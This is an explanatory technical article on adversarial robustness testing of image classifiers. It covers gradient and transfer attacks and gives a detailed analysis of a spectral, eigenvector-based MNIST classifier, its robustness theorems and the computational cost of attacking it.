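# Transfer Attacks for Testing Classifiers Whose Gradients Are Expensive to Compute

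## Background: adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

A transfer attack tests whether small, deliberate changes to an input can cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. The tester works out the changes on a second model that takes less computation, then feeds the changed inputs to the model under test. Testers use this method when the standard attack, which needs thousands of gradients from the tested model, would take too much computation. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) used a transfer attack in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* because the gradients of their handwritten-digit classifier took so much computation. The classifier compares every image with every other image before it labels any of them.

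### Measuring a small change

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and returns one of ten digits. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. For instance, an altered 7 might still look like a 7 to any person, but the classifier labels it as a 3.

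The stated limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Without a budget the attacker's task is trivial, since the attacker could simply swap the 7 for a picture of a 3. Setting one requires a measure of size, and two are common. Write δ for the list of 784 pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change in the list, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_{784}^2}$$

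Changing one pixel from black (0) to white (1) produces a perturbation whose ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are both 1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 produces an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.1 but an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √784, or 2.8. A perturbation budget ε can therefore be interpreted only if its norm is known. A budget of ε = 1 allows any image under ℓ∞, but under ℓ2 it allows a change of only about 0.036 per pixel when spread evenly.

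Above a certain budget, a claim of robustness makes no sense. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. They also report that the median ℓ2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9. The usual ℓ∞ budget on MNIST is 0.3, and changing every pixel by that amount gives an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, which is close to that figure.

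In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early explanation of why changes much smaller than these can fool a classifier. It starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every move raises the score. The total increase is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, that equals the effect of switching about 78 pixels of average weight fully from black to white. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the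 same way.

### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. For N test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and a model f that returns a label,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\right]$$

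The bracket equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an image counts as misclassified if even one δ makes the label wrong.

Trying every possible change to an image is infeasible. Even if each pixel could only go up or down by ε, one MNIST image would have 2^784 altered versions, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

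Some exact methods improve on enumeration. Most of them concern networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we fix which units pass their input through and which output zero, the whole network is linear and finding the worst input is easy, but n units have up to 2^n such patterns. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a solver that postpones much of the splitting into these cases, and its developers used it to check properties of networks with 300 ReLU units each. An ℓ∞ budget around an image is a box, and deciding whether a ReLU network errs anywhere inside a box is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem remains NP-complete even when no layer is more than four units wide.

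So evaluators instead use an attack, which is a method of searching for a δ that makes the model mislabel the image. The measured adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after a particular attack. It is never lower than robust accuracy, and it is higher if the attack misses a δ that would have worked. Many papers report this measured figure as "robust accuracy", so anyone comparing published numbers has to check which quantity each paper means.

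### Following the gradient

The standard searches use the model's loss, a number L(x, y) that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, is a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow and his co-authors turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

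$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. At ε = 0.25, this made one of the stronger MNIST networks of the time misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. For a two-class linear model, this step raises the loss as much as the budget allows, but for a deeper network it may not, because the gradient gives the slope only at the starting image and the slope may change as the pixels move. Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation.

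Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it as the standard attack. Its update for an ℓ∞ budget is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π_ε is the projection that returns the image to the allowed set. In ℓ∞, the projection moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest value within ε, and the attacker also clips pixels to the range from 0 to 1. In ℓ2, the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer, and the step usually follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, rather than its signs. The search normally begins at a random point within the budget. A careful tester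 repeats it from several such points and counts the classifier as failing on the image if any run succeeds.

PGD is also the basis of the main defence, adversarial training. At every training step, the developer runs the attack on the current network and trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. The network learns to keep its loss low on the worst images the attack can find.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. An adversarially trained network had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD. Its accuracy fell to 89.3% under twenty runs of 100 steps, which took fifty times the computation of the single run. Measured accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model, so it is hard to interpret without the number of steps and restarts.

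### What forty steps cost

Each step of PGD takes one forward pass, which computes the loss from the image, and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the loss back to the pixels. A 40-step attack on 1,000 images, the size of the test set that Garg and his co-authors used, takes 40,000 forward and 40,000 backward passes, plus 1,000 forward passes to get the final labels. Restarts multiply this computation, and more steps increase it almost in proportion, as *SDM* (2026) confirms in a comparison of attacks at 10 to 1,000 steps.

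The attack takes very little computation on an ordinary network. A network with a single hidden layer of 200 units has 784 × 200 + 200 × 10 = 158,800 weights. A forward pass needs about one multiplication per weight, and a backward pass to the pixels needs about the same number. The whole attack takes about 13 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

Two properties of ordinary networks keep the computation this low. One backward pass computes all 784 derivatives, whereas estimating them by changing one pixel at a time would take 784 extra forward passes for each gradient. The network also labels each image separately, so the tester can process hundreds in parallel, and the gradient for one image doesn't involve the others. A classifier that compares all its inputs with one another doesn't keep them separate in this way.

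Current practice at small scale is much like the 2017 recipe. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps of ε/4 from three random starts on 28-by-28 images of clothing, and kept the worst result for each image. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) reported timings for Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts its own step size, using 100 steps in batches of 128 on a single Nvidia H100 processor. Against a large network that classifies small colour photographs, the basic attack took 272 seconds and left an accuracy of 70.3%. A slower variant, which pushes the image towards several chosen wrong labels in turn, took 1,938 seconds and left 67.3%. The paper's own modification reached 67.4% in 275 seconds, so a better search closed nearly all of the gap in almost no extra time.

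Researchers do not agree on how many steps are enough. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) treats 10 steps as the standard low-compute setting, but in the tests in *SDM*, Auto-PGD levelled off only after 500. A 10-step attack may be enough to rank a group of models, but it gives only weak evidence that any one of them is robust. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. For an ordinary network, the extra computation is rarely a good reason to skip this check.

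### What an attack needs from the target

The target model is the model whose robustness is being tested. (The term "targeted attack" has a separate meaning: an attack that aims for one particular wrong label.) FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks when run on the target itself, because they need its gradients, and hence its weights and internal structure. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks as those that assume full knowledge of the system. It includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs around how a particular target works, in this category.

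Gradient-free attacks need only the target's outputs. The attacker submits an image, reads the output, alters the image and tries again. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that use the model's score for each class from those that use only the final label. Both kinds need many queries, and Carlini and colleagues regard more than 100,000 as not unusual. White-box and gradient-free attacks are both direct attacks, since both optimize against the target itself.

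In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on a surrogate model and then gives the resulting images to the target unchanged. This can work because an image crafted to fool one model often fools another. The attacker needs nothing from the target while crafting the images, and the target only has to label each one once.

| Attack on 1,000 images | Needs from the target | Work for the target |
|---|---|---|
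| White-box, PGD with 40 steps | Gradients | 41,000 forward and 40,000 backward passes |
| Gradient-free, 100,000 queries per image | Outputs | 100 million forward passes |
| Transfer | Nothing until the final labelling | 1,000 forward passes |

An outsider with no access to a model can use transfer attacks, so surveys usually classify them as black-box, alongside gradient-free attacks. That label fits the spectral classifier badly, because Garg and colleagues had built the target and knew everything about it. They used a surrogate, an adversarially trained network with one hidden layer of 200 units, because the target's own gradient took too much computation.

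## A classifier built on eigenvectors over all pairs of inputs

Garg and colleagues first looked for robust features, which is an easier problem than building a robust classifier. A feature is a rule that assigns a number to each image, and it is robust if the number barely changes when an attacker alters the image within the budget. A rule that assigns every image the same number would be perfectly robust but useless, so they also required the numbers to vary across the dataset. This definition doesn't use labels. To test whether such features can tell digits apart, they trained a simple classifier on them.

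### From images to a graph

The dataset was a subset of MNIST with 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The construction starts by measuring the distance between every pair of these 11,000 images, about 60.5 million distances. In their conference slides, Garg and colleagues advise using the distance in which the features are meant to be robust. On MNIST they used the ℓ2 distance.

Garg and his co-authors used the distances to build two graphs whose nodes are the images. The unweighted graph joins two images if the distance d between them is at most a threshold T = 9. The weighted graph joins every pair, with an edge weight of exp(−0.1 d²), which shrinks quickly as d grows.

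| Distance d | Unweighted graph, T = 9 | Weighted graph, exp(−0.1 d²) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.0273 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.00030 |
| 9.1 | 0 | 0.00025 |

In the weighted graph, an image at distance 6 counts as much as ninety images at distance 9. The unweighted graph treats distances 6 and 9 alike, but an attacker can delete an edge by moving an image from distance 9 to 9.1.

A threshold of 9 is high for MNIST. The median that Carlini and colleagues reported implies that more than half of MNIST images are within that distance of an image of a different digit, so the unweighted graph probably has many edges between different digits.

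### The Laplacian and its second eigenvector

Write A for the matrix whose entry $a_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between images i and j (zero if there is none). The degree of an image is the sum of its edge weights, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. For three images in a row, with one edge from the first to the second and one from the second to the third, it is

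$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per image, that L only rescales. The eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvalues in this example are 0, 1 and 3. The eigenvector for 0 gives all three images the same value. The eigenvector for 1 is proportional to (1, 0, −1), so the two end images get opposite values and the middle image gets the value halfway between them.

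This smoothness follows from an identity that holds for any list of values v:

$$v^T L v = \sum_{(i,j)} a_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

The sum runs over the edges, and each edge adds the squared difference between the values at its two ends, multiplied by its weight. The constant list makes the sum zero, which is why the smallest eigenvalue, λ₁, is always 0. The second eigenvector, v₂, makes the sum as small as possible among lists that are not constant:

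$$v_2 = \arg\min_v \sum_{(i,j)} a_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i v_i = 0, \;\; \sum_i v_i^2 = 1$$

The two constraints force the values to spread out, while the minimization keeps values joined by heavy edges close together. If the graph consists of two dense groups with few edges between them, v₂ is nearly constant within each group and changes across the few connecting edges. The minimum value of the sum is the second eigenvalue, λ₂, which is zero exactly when the graph has two or more disconnected pieces. More generally, von Luxburg (2007) proves in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces.

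Garg and his co-authors noticed that this minimization resembles their definition of a robust feature, which should also give nearby points similar values without being constant. They therefore used each image's entry in v₂ as a feature of that image, and took further features from the next eigenvectors.

The degrees in the MNIST graph vary widely, because some images have many close neighbours and others have few. The plain Laplacian can produce poor features for such graphs. Von Luxburg shows that if an eigenvalue is close to or above the smallest degree in the graph, its eigenvector can be almost zero everywhere except at one node, so the feature only singles out one image. Garg and his co-authors therefore used the scaled Laplacian, $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, which divides each entry of L by the square roots of the two degrees involved. But in the ideal case of separate clusters, scaling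 also multiplies each eigenvector entry by the square root of the node's degree, so images with few neighbours get small values in every feature.

### Twenty features and a linear classifier

The finished classifier uses the eigenvectors for λ₂ to λ₂₁ of the scaled Laplacian. Each has 11,000 entries, one per image, so every image gets 20 numbers in place of its 784 pixels. A linear classifier scores each digit with a weighted sum of these 20 numbers, and training adjusts only the weights, of which there are about 200. The eigenvectors do not depend on the labels.

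For comparison, Garg and his co-authors adversarially trained the 200-unit network that later served as their surrogate. They ran 40 PGD steps of size 0.1 on each batch and updated the network's weights using Adam with a step size of 0.001.

The graph covered all 11,000 images, including the 1,000 test images, and each image's spectral features depend on the other images in the graph. If an attacker changes one pixel, up to 10,999 distances change, which changes the matrix and potentially every feature of every image. To compute a gradient, the attacker has to differentiate through this whole computation. The paper does not specify whether the altered test images entered the graph one at a time or all together. This could affect the result, because if they entered together, the label of one attacked image would depend partly on the other attacked images.

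### How far the features can move

Garg and his co-authors illustrate the idea with two clusters. Points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, and points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart. With T = 6ε, edges join every pair within a cluster and no pair across clusters. If each cluster contains half of the n points, v₂ assigns 1/√n to every point in one cluster and −1/√n to every point in the other.

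Suppose an attacker moves every point by up to ε. The distance between two points can change by at most 2ε, since both can move. Points in the same cluster are still within 6ε of each other, and points in different clusters are still at least 8ε apart, so the graph and every feature stay the same.

Real data rarely separate this cleanly, and Theorem 1 covers the general case. It compares the dataset X with any altered dataset X′ in which each point has moved by at most ε. The graph of X′ must contain every edge of G⁻, the graph of the original data with the stricter threshold T − 2ε, and it cannot contain any edge outside G⁺, the graph with the looser threshold T + 2ε. Write F(X) for the list of feature values, which is v₂ for the plain Laplacian, and mark eigenvalues of the two graphs with the same signs. Then

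$$\min\left(\|F(X) - F(X')\|,\; \|F(X) + F(X')\|\right) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+ - \lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^- - \lambda_2^-}}$$

The left side takes a minimum because v₂ and −v₂ are equally valid eigenvectors. The numerator on the right is how much the second eigenvalue grows from the strict graph to the loose one. It is small if the edges an attacker could add or remove mostly connect points with similar values. The denominator is an eigengap, the difference between neighbouring eigenvalues, here the second and third of the strict graph. A small eigengap means another list of values is almost as smooth as v₂, so a small change to the graph can replace one with the other. In the two-cluster example, λ₂⁺ and λ₂⁻ are both zero, while λ₃⁻ is the number of points in the smaller cluster, so the bound is zero.

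The proof rests on the fact that adding an edge adds a non-negative term to the sum $v^T L v$, so no eigenvalue can fall. Let v′ be the second eigenvector of the altered dataset. Its sum on its own graph is at most λ₂⁺, and its sum on the strict graph is no larger than that. Now split v′ into a part along v₂⁻, the second eigenvector of the strict graph, with coefficient α, and a part at right angles to it, with coefficient β. Both are at right angles to the constant list, and α² + β² = 1. The second part costs at least λ₃⁻ per unit of β², so

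$$\lambda_2^+ \;\ge\; \alpha^2 \lambda_2^- + \beta^2 \lambda_3^- \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta^2 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_2^+ - \lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^- - \lambda_2^-}$$

After a sign flip if necessary, v′ lies within √2·|β| of v₂⁻. The same argument applies to the unaltered dataset, so the distance from its eigenvector to v₂⁻ is also at most √2 times the square root of this ratio. By the triangle inequality, the two eigenvectors are at most twice that far apart, which gives the factor 2√2.

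The Davis–Kahan theorem, an earlier standard result of this kind, bounds the change in an eigenvector by the size of the change in the matrix divided by an eigengap. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) derives a version that needs only the eigengap of the original matrix. Using it to bound an attacker's effect still requires a limit on how much the matrix can change. Theorem 1 instead uses two eigenvalues that a tester can compute from the clean data. Its bound can also be much tighter. If the attacker can add or remove edges only within two separate clusters, the matrix may change a great deal while λ₂ stays at zero.

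### When the bound is informative

Two unit vectors are at most √2 apart if we can flip the sign of one. Theorem 1 therefore adds information only if its right-hand side is below √2, which requires the ratio under the square root to be below 1/4.

A useful guarantee for individual images requires a far smaller ratio. Garg and his co-authors note that if the total change is at most δ, then 99% of the points change by no more than 10δ/√n. A typical feature value is about 1/√n, so keeping these changes smaller than that requires δ < 0.1, and hence a ratio below 1/800. The bound does not cover the remaining 1% of the 11,000 images, and all 110 of them could be among the 1,000 test images.

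The theorem also gives no bound if two images each have no neighbour within T − 2ε. The strict graph then has at least three disconnected pieces, so λ₂⁻ and λ₃⁻ are both zero, which makes the denominator zero.

Theorem 2 extends the result to k features at once. Its ratio is (λ⁺ₖ₊₁ − λ₂⁻) / (λ⁻ₖ₊₂ − λ₂⁻), which must also be below 1/4 to rule anything out. For the 20 features used on MNIST, even with no attack, λ₂₂ would have to lie more than four times as far above λ₂ as λ₂₁ does. Ten perfectly separated digits would produce a jump like that after the tenth eigenvalue, but there is no obvious reason to expect one after the twenty-first. The paper does not report the eigenvalues of its MNIST graph.

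Theorem 2 also allows any invertible linear transformation between the old features and the new ones. Garg and his co-authors argue that this is harmless, since a linear classifier can compensate for the transformation if the training images undergo it too. But this assumes the developer fits the classifier to the transformed features. A classifier with fixed weights could mislabel images after such a transformation, even if the distances between features hardly changed.

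Neither theorem strictly applies to the models that Garg and his co-authors tested. The theorems concern the plain Laplacian of a thresholded graph, but both spectral models use the scaled Laplacian, and one of the models has no threshold. The proof relies on the fact that adding edges cannot lower the eigenvalues of the plain Laplacian, which is not true of the scaled one. In the three-image example, joining the two ends lowers the scaled Laplacian's largest eigenvalue from 2 to 1.5.

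*Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that the smoothest Laplacian eigenvectors often remain stable when random noise is added to the data. This is some evidence that they would remain stable under attack, but it does not prove it, because an attacker can choose the changes that affect the eigenvectors most.

### Adding one new image

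Theorem 1 covers an attacker who can move every point in the dataset, including the training images. In ordinary use, the training images are fixed and the attacker alters only the image that the classifier is about to label. For this case, Garg and his co-authors add the new image x to the training graph, join it to every training image within distance T, and recompute the eigenvectors. The feature of x is its entry in the new v₂. They choose the sign of the new v₂ that agrees better with the original v₂ on the training images.

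Theorem 3 bounds how far this feature can move when x moves by at most ε. Only x moves, so the strict and loose graphs now differ only in the edges that touch x, where their thresholds are T − ε and T + ε. The bound has the same form as before, with 6√2 in place of 2√2. If the training set is large enough and its eigengap is usually large, the bound holds for 95% of new images, with 95% probability over the choice of training set.

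Fewer edges can change in this case, so the numerator should be smaller. But the theorem bounds the change in one entry by the change in the whole eigenvector, and a typical entry is only about 0.01 with 10,000 training images. The bound falls below that only if the ratio of eigenvalue differences is less than about 1 in 720,000. The paper does not measure this ratio on MNIST.

The MNIST test falls between these two cases, since its graph contains all the test images but the attacker does not change the 10,000 training images. Theorem 1 allows every point to move, so it also covers an attacker who moves only some of them. For a plain, thresholded version of the model, it would therefore apply even if all 1,000 altered images entered the graph together.

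### From stable features to stable labels

All three theorems limit changes in features, but a small change in features can still change a label. A linear classifier picks the digit with the highest score, so the label is safe only if its lead over the second-highest score exceeds any change the attacker can cause in that lead. Because a typical feature value is only about 0.01, the classifier may need large weights to produce clearly different scores, and large weights magnify small changes in the features. The paper reports neither the weights nor the leads.

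One of the three NeurIPS 2018 reviewers of the paper by Garg and colleagues accepted that robust features should help a linear classifier, but asked for theory, or at least intuition, on why they would help a non-linear one such as a neural network.

For one artificial dataset, Garg and his co-authors obtain a guarantee that extends to labels. The points lie on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, the inner of which has radius 1, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 apart, while pairs that involve the outer sphere are further apart. A threshold slightly above √2 therefore joins all the inner points and leaves each outer point isolated. Moving a new point slightly almost never changes its edges, so its features, and hence its label, stay the same. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails on this task because points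 on the outer sphere are generally closer to inner points than to other outer points. On MNIST, the threshold T = 9 does not separate distances this cleanly.

Thorpe and Wang (2021), in *Robust Certification for Laplace Learning on Geometric Graphs*, proved a guarantee on labels for a related classifier. It minimizes the same sum of squared differences, but holds the values of the labelled points fixed at their labels and rounds the values of the others. If an attacker moves every point by up to r in ℓ2, then with high probability the labels stay the same outside a small region near the boundary between the classes. The probability of failure shrinks as N·hᵈ grows, where N is the number of points, h is the distance scale of the graph and d is the number of dimensions. For MNIST images d is 784, and even h = 0.9 makes hᵈ about 10⁻³⁶, so the theorem guarantees little unless its unspecified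 constants are enormous.

To get usable numbers, Thorpe and Wang estimated the constants from part of their labelled data. For a classifier telling 1s from 7s with 1,000 labelled images, these estimates gave a radius of 0.703. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its original 98.9% under five attacks, but four of these were transfer attacks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence.

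### The lower bound and the reviewers' doubts

Theorem 4 addresses a broader question: could any other method find more robust features on the same data? Suppose that some function, however constructed, changes by at most δ in total when every point moves by up to ε. Then the spectral feature from the graph with threshold 2ε/3 changes by at most δ′ when every point moves by up to ε/6, where

$$\left(\frac{\delta'}{\delta}\right)^2 = \frac{8\,(m + 1)}{g}$$

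Here m is the largest number of neighbours that any point has within distance ε, and g is the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of the graph with threshold ε/3. If the spectral feature is fragile even though the fraction is small, no function on that dataset can be very robust. This is why Garg and his co-authors call the theorem a lower bound.

On MNIST, the fraction is not small. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) lists 3.03 as the smallest ℓ2 distance between images of different digits in a sample of 10,000. In such a sample, for any ε below about 9, the graph with threshold ε/3 has no edge between different digits. It therefore has at least ten disconnected pieces, λ₂ and λ₃ are both zero, and δ′ is infinite. A change of size 9 is enough to turn a typical digit into a different one, so the theorem gives no information at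 any budget worth testing. Garg and his co-authors say that meaningful bounds would often need an extremely large dataset, and they describe the result as mainly of theoretical interest.

Later researchers obtained lower bounds that concern labels directly. If two images of different digits are no more than twice the budget apart, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and any classifier must then get one of them wrong. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) applies this idea to two classes. It computes all the distances between their images and pairs the images off to find the smallest loss any classifier could achieve. Adversarially trained networks had higher losses than this minimum, and on MNIST their training no longer converged at ℓ2 budgets above 3.8. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General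 Loss Functions* (2025) extends such bounds to several classes and applies them to 200 images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9.

Garg and his co-authors also checked whether their upper bound predicts robustness in practice. They made 45 datasets, one for each pair of digits, and adversarially trained a small network on each. They compared each network's error under an ℓ2 attack of size 1 with the ratio from Theorem 1, and found a correlation of 0.52 after removing one outlier. The ratio came from scaled Laplacians, and the thresholds of the strict and loose graphs were 2 apart, whereas Theorem 1 would require a difference of 4 for an attack of that size. The experiment therefore supports a general link between the shape of the data and robustness, but it does not test the bound.

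The NeurIPS reviewers liked the idea more than the numerical results. One praised the connection to graph theory as novel but noted that some of the lower bounds were vacuous on problems of realistic size. Another found the plot of the 45 datasets unconvincing, called the bounds "very loose" and asked whether they were useful at all. The same reviewer asked whether there was a constructive way to choose the threshold and whether each new input requires a new graph. The last question matters most to an attacker, because the construction for new points does require a new graph for each input.

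## What a gradient through the eigenvectors costs

Garg and colleagues called the gradient of their classifier "computationally extremely expensive" but gave no figure. The actual computing time depends heavily on how the tester sets up the attack. On one current data-centre GPU, 40 steps of PGD against all 1,000 test images would take a few minutes in one setup and more than two days in another. The thresholded version of the model has a different problem, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

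### From the loss to the pixels

A change to a pixel changes the edge weights, which change the Laplacian, its eigenvectors, the features and the loss. The gradient is computed backwards along this chain. The first step, from the loss to the features, is easy because the linear classifier has only about 200 weights. Let ℓ be the loss and $g_k$ the vector of its derivatives with respect to the entries of the eigenvector $v_k$. If the loss is computed on image i alone, only the i-th entry of $g_k$ is non-zero.

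The next link is the derivative of an eigenvector. If the Laplacian L changes by a small amount dL, then differentiating $L v_k = \lambda_k v_k$ gives

$$dL\,v_k + L\,dv_k = d\lambda_k\,v_k + \lambda_k\,dv_k$$

Now multiply both sides from the left by another eigenvector, $v_m^T$. The term with $d\lambda_k$ disappears because $v_m$ and $v_k$ are at right angles, and $v_m^T L$ equals $\lambda_m v_m^T$. What remains is the part of $dv_k$ that lies along $v_m$. There is no part along $v_k$ itself, since $v_k$ keeps length 1. Adding up the parts gives

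$$dv_k = \sum_{m \ne k} v_m\,\frac{v_m^T\,dL\,v_k}{\lambda_k - \lambda_m}$$

A change in the matrix mixes every other eigenvector into $v_k$, most strongly those whose eigenvalues are close to $\lambda_k$.

To get from the loss to an edge weight, the attacker needs one more list of numbers for each eigenvector:

$$u_k = \sum_{m \ne k} v_m\,\frac{v_m^T g_k}{\lambda_k - \lambda_m} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_{ij}} = \sum_{k=2}^{21} \big(u_k(i) - u_k(j)\big)\big(v_k(i) - v_k(j)\big)$$

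The second formula is for the plain Laplacian. In the scaled Laplacian, changing one weight also changes the degrees of two images, which adds terms to the formula but requires no more eigenvectors.

The last link is the derivative of the edge weight $a_{ij} = \exp(-0.1\,d^2)$ with respect to the pixels of image i:

$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial x_i} = -0.2\,(x_i - x_j)\,a_{ij}$$

This vector points from image i towards image j, because moving closer increases the edge's weight. Its length is 0.033 for a neighbour at distance 6 and only 0.0005 for one at distance 9, so near neighbours dominate the gradient. Nearly all the computation goes into finding the two sets of vectors, $v_k$ and $u_k$. Once the attacker has them, one image takes about 9 million more multiplications.

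### One altered image or a thousand

The full matrix for the 11,000 images has 121 million entries and takes up 0.97 GB in double precision, at 8 bytes per number. That fits easily in the memory of a data-centre GPU.

The direct approach is a full decomposition, which finds all 11,000 eigenvectors. *Pipelined Dense Symmetric Eigenvalue Decomposition on Multi-GPU Architectures* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives operation counts of about 4n³ for one standard method and 6n³ for another. For n = 11,000 that is 5 to 8 trillion operations, and doubling the number of images would multiply the count by eight.

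Every PGD step changes the matrix and so requires a new decomposition. If the tester attacks each image separately and leaves the other 999 test images clean, each image has its own matrix at each step, so 40 steps on 1,000 images require 40,000 decompositions. The tester can instead put all 1,000 altered images into one graph and raise the sum of their losses. One decomposition per step then gives the derivatives for all 784,000 pixels, so the whole attack needs only 40 decompositions.

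The two attacks assume different threat models. In the separate attack, the attacker controls one input and the rest of the graph is clean. In the joint attack, the attacker controls 1,000 of the 11,000 images, and altering one can help get another misclassified. Accuracy under the joint attack may therefore be lower, and it does not measure the classifier's robustness to a single altered image. To test that, one can still craft the examples jointly, then put each into an otherwise clean graph. This requires solving 1,000 more eigenproblems, and any image the classifier still mislabels is a valid adversarial example for the single-image case.

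Finite differences avoid derivatives. The tester raises one pixel slightly, lowers it slightly and compares the two losses. One gradient for one image takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 evaluations, each with its own eigenproblem, so the full attack would need 62.7 million evaluations. Sharing one graph does not reduce this number, because every pixel of every image needs two evaluations.

### Run times on recent hardware

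The closest published measurement comes from materials simulation. *GPU acceleration of the numerical-atomic-orbital DFT code OpenMX with GEMMul8* (2026) reports 25 rounds of a calculation with a matrix of dimension 9,984.

In the OpenMX tests, the eigenvalue stage took 88 to 95 seconds, or about 3.5 to 3.8 seconds per round, with the dense part of the work on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. Scaling by n³ gives roughly 5 seconds for 11,000 images.

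Timings for larger matrices suggest a lower figure. In *Extracting the Potential of Emerging Hardware Accelerators for Symmetric Eigenvalue Decomposition*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) report 80.4 seconds for a matrix of dimension 50,000 on an H100, which scales down to 0.9 seconds. But that run apparently computed only eigenvalues, and GPUs are less efficient on smaller matrices. In the same tests, one of the core routines performed about seven times as many operations per second at dimension 32,768 as at 8,192. So five seconds is the safer estimate.

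An ordinary workstation is much slower. *symveig* (2026) reports about 56 seconds for a complex matrix of dimension 4,096. Complex matrices take about four times as much work as real ones, so a real matrix of dimension 11,000 would take about four and a half minutes on that machine.

| 40 PGD steps on 1,000 images | Eigenproblems | H100, 5 seconds each | Workstation, 4.5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
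| All images in one graph | 40 | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| One image at a time | 40,000 | 2.3 days | 4 months |
| One image at a time, finite differences | 62.7 million | 10 years | over 500 years |

"Extremely expensive" fairly describes the separate attack on a workstation, at least with full decompositions, but not the joint attack. The joint attack would have taken about a day even if 2018 hardware was several times slower.

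### Computing less

Much of this work is unnecessary. About 50 million of the 60.5 million pairs consist of two training images, and their distances never change, so the tester can compute them once and store them. Each step of an attack on one image then needs only 10,999 new distances, which take under 9 million multiplications, compared with 47 billion for the full set.

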